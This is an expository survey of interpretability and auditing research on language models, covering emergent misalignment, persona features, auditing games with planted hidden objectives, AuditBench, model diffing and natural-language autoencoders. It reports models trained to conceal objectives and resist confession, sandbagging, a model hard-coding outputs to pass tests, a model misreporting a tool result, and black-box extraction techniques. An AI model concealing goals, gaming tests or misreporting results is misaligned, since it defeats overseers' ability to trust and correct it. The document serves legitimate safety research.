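Researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out why. Their study is among the best examples of interpretability explaining a strange behaviour.

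The researchers first showed that training on bad advice can make a model misaligned, just as training on bad code can. They fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of several subjects, using 6,000 questions with wrong answers. The version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to get money quickly. Versions trained on correct answers didn't become misaligned.

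Wang and colleagues then trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, and searched the features as follows:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and measured how much each feature's average activity changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that increased most across nine misaligned versions.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, and another model graded the answers for misalignment.
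4. They tuned the steering strength for the 40 most effective features so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and ended up with ten.

The most effective feature had the tenth-largest increase. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active when users tried to get round the model's rules, especially by asking it to play a character with no rules. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature.

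Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from misaligned versions made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the version trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

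The feature may also explain why narrow training had such a broad effect. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards the toxic persona, it became better at predicting the wrong answers in the training data. Training can therefore reduce the model's prediction error by strengthening the persona, which also causes other bad behaviour.

The feature could also serve as an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice and 75% for code. A behavioural test broader than the 44 prompts used might have caught the problem sooner.

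Later work found other features that control the same behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the feature whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. This feature is most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned version of the model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Weakening it in the original model caused little misalignment, so it seems to protect against the behaviour without driving it.

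Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the features that change most needn't cause the behaviour. They compared misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts, and used gradients to estimate which features had made the misaligned answers more likely. A different feature came top, which they named "provocative". Steering an aligned model towards it raised misalignment by 53%, which must mean percentage points because that model had shown no misalignment. The feature also made a model more likely to endorse users' beliefs inappropriately.

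*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Steering had the largest effect in Gemma 3 27B, where strengthening a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 62% in one version of the model. In misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B, weakening a feature linked to megalomaniacal declarations cut the rate to about 1%.

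They also steered with features chosen at random from those that had changed most. In three models, steering with these features produced misaligned answers less than 0.3% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the features selected by meaning. So the names helped, but only about a fifth of the selected features caused any misalignment.

The 62% is higher than the 35% that fine-tuning produced in the same model. It measures how strongly the feature can affect the model, not how much the feature contributed to the original problem. Suppressing a feature in the misaligned model gives better evidence of its contribution, and suppressing some of the features that were best at causing misalignment was a poor way to remove it.

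The experiments show that persona features can cause and suppress emergent misalignment, but not that the toxic persona is its only cause. Fine-tuning the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment, and this repair did not require knowing about the feature. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew the behaviour, could trigger it reliably and had the model from before the fine-tuning. Investigators auditing a model for a planted behaviour may have none of these advantages.

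### A microprocessor as a test

Nobody has a correct description of GPT-4o's internals to check the names against. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) avoided this problem by applying methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

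| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and 1,565 for none | The remaining 385 weren't specialised for particular games |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the screen | Some responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel | The examples examined had no direct role in setting brightness |
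| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator | The accumulator's effect on the registers during Pitfall |
| Summarising all activity with six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions |

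The first row is the most useful warning for someone debugging a network. A transistor whose removal stops Donkey Kong but not the other games does something simple, such as helping to add two numbers, that Donkey Kong happens to depend on. It only looks specific to that game. Similarly, a feature whose removal changes "el" to "la" might do something much more general than represent gender.

Jonas and Kording had unlimited data and a perfect wiring diagram, so more recording wouldn't have helped. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Patching comes closer to isolating a single operation, because the doctor and nurse sentences differ in only one word. The chip study didn't try patching or sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't show that they fail, but it is a reason to test such methods on systems we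 already understand.

### What a testable explanation needs

Lee and colleagues argue that a debugging claim about a network's internals needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone changes that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. They think many current explanations don't meet these requirements. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, or works on one input but not on a similar one, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour.

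They return to the translation model and suppose that in its training data every doctor was male and every man was a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose "el". The training sentences can't show whether it detects doctors or men, but new ones can:

| New sentence | If the neuron detects doctors | If it detects men |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor is a man | Active | Active |
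| The doctor is a woman | Active | Inactive |
| The nurse is a man | Inactive | Active |

If the neuron detects doctors, the model is basing the gender on the job. If it detects men, the neuron itself isn't biased, but a developer would still have to explain why it was active for a sentence that gave no gender.

Real features can have the same problem. Lee and colleagues cite a feature that researchers had linked to refusals in chats, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text. *Position* (2026) notes that researchers who find a circuit (a group of parts that performs a task) in one network usually don't know whether it exists in a larger version or in a copy trained from a different random start.

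*Polymorphism Is Rotation* recommends setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that nobody can weaken a claim after it fails. For the translation model, a researcher could predict that suppressing the neuron will at least halve the preference for "el" in at least 80 of 100 new sentences about doctors, and will change at most five of 100 translations where the English states the gender. If suppression halves the preference in only 60 of the doctor sentences, the claim has failed, even if those 60 look convincing.

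### Convincing results from random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that interpretability has similar problems. Its example is a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Several patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

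A correction for multiple tests removes the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. Even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, and a probe can learn to use it, so a high score doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and reporting how much better the real one does. The chance of the real network beating all of 20 randomised ones by luck is at most 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

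Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran two such checks in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The first used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Wang and colleagues also used TopK, but GPT-4o's real features may be harder to recover than artificial ones.

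Next, they trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions of the features predict their activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features detect known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well features support targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores show that an autoencoder can pass the usual tests without having found the network's own features. Trained features may still be meaningful, because the partly random autoencoders did learn something. In one version, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point, which left considerable room to adjust.

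This weakens confidence in the name "toxic persona" more than in the steering results. Adding that direction changed GPT-4o's behaviour whether or not the name describes it well, and random features rarely had a similar effect in Vetter and colleagues' tests.

### How defenders reply

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also discusses several defences of the field. One is that the failures belong to particular methods, and better methods will fix them. The paper answers that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines, are the same statistical checks it recommends. Another defence is that a network carries out a particular algorithm, so a correct explanation exists. That may be so, but researchers still need evidence that distinguishes the correct explanation from others that fit. Choosing the simplest one doesn't always work, because several equally simple circuits can account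 for the same behaviour.

A more practical defence of explanations is based on what people can do with them. Wang and colleagues say that the autoencoder immediately gave them hypotheses to test, and that they made faster progress with it than with simpler ways of studying activations. This is their impression, not a measured comparison. Still, a debugger can use an unreliable name as a lead, like a high Ochiai score. If the name is wrong, a well-designed experiment should show that, and the debugger will have lost some time.

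### Eight experts with a steering tool

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers try this kind of debugging on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Their tool listed the features that had contributed most to a prediction, with example images for each. Participants could use a slider to set a feature anywhere from zero to double its original strength and see the new prediction.

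In the first task, CLIP misidentified what a picture showed because of words written on it. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted CLIP's guess towards a lower-status job, such as nurse instead of doctor. All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. Seven did so by suppressing features they suspected. Before steering, the participants who expressed strong trust in the explanations based it on how plausible they seemed. Afterwards, six participants based their trust on how the model had responded.

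The perfect success rate is weak evidence about harder bugs, because the cause was visible in the pictures. The study also had no comparison group working without the tool. One participant corrected the prediction in the first task without recognising the problem or identifying the feature responsible, so correcting a prediction doesn't require understanding the fault.

Three participants warned that a fix for one picture might not work on others, and three worried that changing one feature would affect other features. Suppressing the "woman" feature may correct CLIP's label from "nurse" to "doctor" in one photograph, but it could also make CLIP worse at matching captions that mention women. A developer would have to test the change on many other images before considering it a fix.

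## Outside and inside methods compared on planted behaviours

The experts who steered CLIP could see in the pictures what had misled it, but usually nobody knows what an investigation ought to find. That makes it hard to tell a method that works from one that produces plausible stories. An auditing game avoids this problem. One group trains a model, called a model organism, to have a hidden behaviour, and a second group tries to find the behaviour without being told what it is. The first group knows the right answer, so it can score the second group's. Researchers can also repeat the game with different tools to measure how much each one helps.

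### The first game and its automated rerun

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to try to get high scores from reward models, the programs that compute the reward in training. They taught it 52 invented preferences of reward models, such as one for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then trained the model to conceal its objective and gave it to four teams.

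Three teams could examine the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the objective. This shows that access helped, but not that interpretability did, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. A team that finds thousands of training documents about what reward models rate highly may not need to examine the model's activations.

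A human team can audit a given model only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the teams with AI agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). Their investigator agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer program pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

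Interpretability and training-data search were the key tools. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may succeed less often on other models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which some models deliberately do badly on tests. Black-box access likewise wasn't enough to identify those models.

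### AuditBench

A single model can't show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. There are 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team planted each behaviour in two ways:

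- **Transcripts.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents, which reported that evaluators had seen the behaviour in PRISM-4, the fictional assistant that Llama was to play.

They then trained each model not to confess, also in two ways. In the first, the model imitated conversations from which another model had removed any confession. In the second, called KTO, it was also given the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that without the training not to confess, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2%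 and 1%.

The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. There were 13 set-ups, one with plain chat only and 12 that added a tool. Each model had 16 runs in each set-up, for a total of 11,648.

Three of the black-box tools changed the form of the input. Prefilling writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. User sampling has the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with no chat format. The agent could use each tool by itself or in a scaffolded version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs and the tool ran them all at once. A seventh black-box tool supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated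 tester that puts models through set scenarios, mostly about sabotage.

The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows the tokens a middle layer's activations would produce if they went straight to the output.

| Set-up | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
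| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Plain chat was enough to find behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery. The three best tools were all black-box, but a customer with only a chat window couldn't use them, because chat windows don't let users write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format.

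The averages hide large differences between the four groups of models:

| Planted with | Trained against confession by | White-box tools, on average | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9%, against 40.2% for plain chat | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse than plain chat | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Within a point of plain chat | Modest gain |
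| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse than plain chat | At most 2.1 points better than plain chat |

White-box tools helped only on the easiest group. Scaffolded text completion did far better there, but its success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The four groups are the same size, so the figures imply that it averaged only about 31% on transcript-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when given raw text to continue, so the tool was partly recovering the training data. A model with an accidental fault may not contain training data in such a convenient form.

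Neither inside nor outside methods worked well on the hardest group of models. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes small sets of extra weights that get a model to report what it has learned. With AuditBench's investigator, these adapters beat every white-box and black-box tool, including the scaffolded ones, and 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behaviour at least some of the time. Adapters count as a white-box method because they change the network, but using them doesn't require interpreting activations.

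### Two cases where a tool made the difference

One AuditBench behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder returned features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent used the feature names as leads for behavioural probes, asking about AI policy until the bias appeared.

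A difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time in a single comparison, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example from 672 pairings of a model with a tool. Across AuditBench, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Other tools did better on the same model. The activation oracle led to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each did so in 15.

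This model also accounts for 1.8 points of the 6.7-point white-box gain. The autoencoder and the oracle together had 20 more successes on it than plain chat would have had, and the easiest group had 1,120 white-box runs in total. Because the group has only 14 models, a few such behaviours can determine whether the tools appear to help.

In the second case, no white-box tool helped. The model that praised Anthropic researchers behaved normally with everyone else, so the agent rarely saw anything odd. Scaffolded user sampling made the model write users' messages, and many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared the model's replies to users from different AI companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

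### Why good evidence didn't always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. They gave each tool's output to a language model that knew the hidden behaviour and asked whether the output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on this test didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

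First, the agent underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding used the tools for the agent, which is why the same three tools were useless without scaffolding and best with it.

Noise was another problem, because models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these instead of continuing its own search. Agents that read Petri's transcripts were similarly distracted. They questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. With Petri, the agent found one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found concern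 for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 using plain chat.

The third reason is that it's easier to recognise evidence for a known answer than to think of the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected output only for the test cases. Its autoencoder features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew about the cheating would see the connection, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. They also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agents took this for flattery.

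A tool's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help someone debug. This applies to many of the interpretability tests in the previous section.

### A fault nobody had planted

While checking their models, Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. In 2,240 of them (20.3%), the model finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. Models trained with KTO produced 2,235 of these transcripts.

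That association led them to the KTO training data. On average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, and all of these were among the examples the model was meant to follow. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst model, the share of responses flagged for invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

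They found the cause by reading outputs, splitting them by training method and inspecting the data, much as OpenAI did with its goblins. The retraining also tested the explanation directly. None of these steps required looking at activations, but they required the training data, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have.

### How far the investigator affects the result

AuditBench compares tools using one investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best now available, so its ranking might not hold for a stronger one. A stronger investigator might call the tools more often, ignore false leads and make better use of an autoencoder's features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. But a stronger agent might also get more out of plain chat, so the comparison wouldn't necessarily shift towards the inside methods.

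In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model audited clinical prediction networks containing planted structure from outside, with only a calculator and the ability to send queries. It chose a reference, searched for departures from it, then measured and described them. Once a person knew what kind of problem to look for, a few lines of code did as well. The language model also reported quirks left over from the networks' training as faithfully as the planted structure, so an accurate description of a network doesn't necessarily describe a fault.

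### How the making of the models affects the result

The other big objection is that Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in their models with brief training on one subject, whereas an accidental fault may develop gradually, from data about many subjects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this kind of training leaves marks that are easy to read.

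One study ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in its activations over the first five tokens. Although the web text was unrelated to the planted subject, converting the average change into tokens produced words such as "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking. Steering the model with the average change made its answers resemble the training data.

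They gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which then had to work out what each of 33 models had trained on:

| What the agent had | Found the general subject | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This result favours an inside method much more clearly than anything in AuditBench. One difference is that the agent could compare the model with its original, whereas AuditBench's white-box tools examined only the finished model. But the result may depend more on the models than on the method. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, the marks faded, and once half the training text was unrelated, the agents no longer reliably identified even the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many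 subjects, left little or no trace.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the training method more directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in small open models: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The habit's strength therefore could not explain why a tool found it more easily in some models than in others.

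The differences were large, and the ranking of the methods varied by habit. The habit was usually hardest to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal training data, which is probably closest to how accidental faults arise. It was also hard to find in distilled models, which started without the habit and learned it by imitating the answers of a model that had it. Activation oracles led to the right habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the distilled ones.

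Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, unlike in Minder and colleagues' results. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the habit clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. These models had only about a billion weights and their habits were simple, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. Still, if a tool succeeds on one model and fails on another that behaves the same way, a score from one kind of model organism isn't a measure of the tool.

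Training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some had lost the ability to explain their decisions, which puts an investigator who relies on chat at a disadvantage. Damage can also make inside methods less effective. Across 19 models with planted habits, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their original knowledge and chat ability.

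The artefacts affect the comparison in different directions. Narrow training leaves traces that help inside methods, document training helps text completion, and damage can make either kind of method look worse. AuditBench's use of four kinds of model is a strength because it shows that the ranking of methods changes between them. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested three of their retrained models for damage and found that these kept 95.4% of the original's ability to follow instructions.

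### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers often have the version of a model from before its latest training. Comparing the new model with that version is usually easier than examining the new model alone, because developers can ignore most of what the two share. In Szablewski and colleagues' tests, activation oracles and the logit lens generally did better with such a comparison than without one.

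Researchers can also compare two versions of a model from outside, using only their replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to both versions and looked for systematic differences in the replies. In one method, a language model described the differences between each pair of replies and summarised those that recurred. In the other, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder processed the replies, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often for one version. The two methods were about equally accurate. The autoencoder picked out details such as the characters used to draw tables, while the language model gave broader descriptions.

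Both methods detected that one model gave risky financial advice. Both missed another model's hidden assumption that the user was a woman, because the model never stated it in reply to these prompts. They detected only a side effect of the training, which was that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed. Both also found differences Google hadn't documented between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%.

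More information is available from the scores that a model gives to every possible next token, most of which never appear in a reply. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores in three steps:

1. Run both versions on about 1,000 pieces of ordinary text, and subtract the old score from the new one for every token at each of the first 30 positions.
2. At each position, note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
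3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and rank the tokens by that count.

They tried this on an open copy of the model from the first auditing game. "Kotlin", "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements were high on the list, and each matches one of the 52 invented preferences. At least a third of the 52 had a matching token. This is a good start for an investigator, but the researchers already had the list of preferences to match the tokens against. Someone who saw only "chocolate" would still have to discover that the model adds it to recipes, and why.

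The method also found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, even when two-thirds of the training data was unrelated to the planted subject. In this case, the network's full output was more useful than its internal activity. Few customers could use the method, because it requires complete scores from both versions.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two more comparison methods on AuditBench. One keeps only the strongest direction of change in the weights, and the other exaggerates the differences between the two versions' token scores. The weight method greatly improved on earlier methods for document-trained models but was close to the baseline on transcript-trained ones, the same split that Sheshadri and colleagues found. The token-score method performed as well without using the weights. It also worked without the original model, by comparing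 the suspect model with a version given a prompt about safety.

A different kind of comparison measures how easily a model learns. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a suspect model and a control on open examples of a behaviour, but let only a small share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less change to show it everywhere. They measure this as:

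R = score with a limited share of the weights / score with all of them

An R near 1 means the small change was enough. In the first experiment, five models misbehaved only when the system prompt suggested that nobody was checking the replies. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished these models from clean ones, which ten prompting tricks had failed to do. The method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from their original model, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the weights could change.

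The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. But the auditor still has to suspect roughly the right behaviour. The seven models also showed their behaviour clearly, and nobody has compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* reported a similar limit in a game where one team had to pick the compromised model from a nearly identical pair. With language models, the team needed some hint about the unwanted behaviour to audit effectively.

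Comparison also depends on having a suitable earlier version. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many leading models have no natural reference. Even when one exists, comparison misses any behaviour that both versions share, just as differential testing misses a bug that two programs have in common.

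## Outside and inside methods compared on behaviours nobody planted

Planted behaviours often leave traces in the activations that don't fit the conversation, and investigators can look for them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave auditing agents a version of the first auditing game's model, which tries to please reward models. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then used a natural-language autoencoder to describe the activations. The descriptions mentioned "known reward model biases". Because this phrase had nothing to do with the recipe, it led the agent to the hidden objective.

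In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to models trained to keep a secret word. They recovered the word for most of the models they tested by describing how each one's activations differed from the original model's.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that when nobody planted a behaviour, its cause is usually an ordinary feature of the input. Gemma misstated the range of `randomNum` because of the names `max` and `min` in the prompt. Since those names were in the prompt, a description of Gemma's activations that mentions a minimum and a maximum is unsurprising and doesn't show that the names caused the error.

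### Three faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to investigate several faults that nobody had planted. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no correct description to compare the text with. The researchers instead measure how well the tool's second model rebuilds the activation from the first model's description. They report this as the fraction of variance explained:

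FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 is perfect. The Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. Text can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training the pair on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, but the descriptions still often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them by other means. The tool is slow because each description takes about 500 tokens, and describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000.

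**Replies in the wrong language.** Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the Russian example, the user's mention of vodka probably didn't cause the switch, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, each switching to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

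The model seemed to settle on a language with almost no evidence. The researchers therefore suspected that some fine-tuning examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. Retraining the model without them would directly test whether they caused the behaviour.

**A misreported tool result.** In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to run code to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and used that instead of the tool's result. References to deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the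 model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

An attribution graph supported this explanation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 did. An engineer could also test the explanation from outside by giving the model a sum too hard for it to solve while reading. If the explanation is right, the model should then report the tool's number.

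Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated that an answer was 24 but repeatedly wrote 48, while appearing increasingly frustrated. The reported cause is that the model had memorised the problem with the wrong answer during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already suspected this and used the autoencoder to check it. They say its descriptions helped them trace the behaviour to the training data. Changing the numbers in the problem would be a simple further test, because a memorised answer shouldn't carry over to a different sum.

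### Guessing the cause from the symptom

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these causes could be guessed without the tool. They described each behaviour without its cause to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked each model ten times for its five best explanations. Both models' training data ended before the autoencoder study came out, so they couldn't have learned the answers from it. Opus 4.8 judged which guesses matched the reported cause.

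In a fourth case, Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had chosen the last word before starting the line.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess right | Opus 4.1: right within three | Opus 4.5: first guess right | Opus 4.5: right within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
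| Couplet | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Recurring wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Even in the worst case, the reported cause was among the first three guesses six times out of ten. This weakens the claim that the explanations would have been hard to find without the tool. However, Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they described the symptoms, so their wording may have made the causes easier to guess. Four cases are also too few to represent odd behaviour in general.

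An investigator still has to pick the right guess from the list, because Opus 4.5 put the faulty training data first only three times in ten. The early references to Russian gave the researchers a reason to doubt that vodka was the trigger, but so did changing "vodka" to "champagne", which didn't require looking inside the model.

The tool may be more useful before anyone has noticed a symptom. Karvonen and colleagues accept that it can help people scan many transcripts for unusual descriptions, or suggest what might be hidden in a fine-tuned model.

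### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether inside methods help choose between explanations. They used prompt edits that CHIVE had already tried, so they knew the results. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim about one edit, then gave the probability that the claim was true. For example, the claim might be that renaming `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` would change Gemma's error rate by at least 30 percentage points.

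The claims covered only edits that had clearly changed the behaviour or clearly had no effect on it. The false claims were plausible too, because CHIVE's investigator had chosen to try each of those edits.

One version of the predictor saw only the conversation. The others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Each autoencoder call covered up to 32 tokens.

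The researchers scored the predictions with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true claims receive probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false claims receive 0.6 and 0.2. The true claim has the higher probability in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

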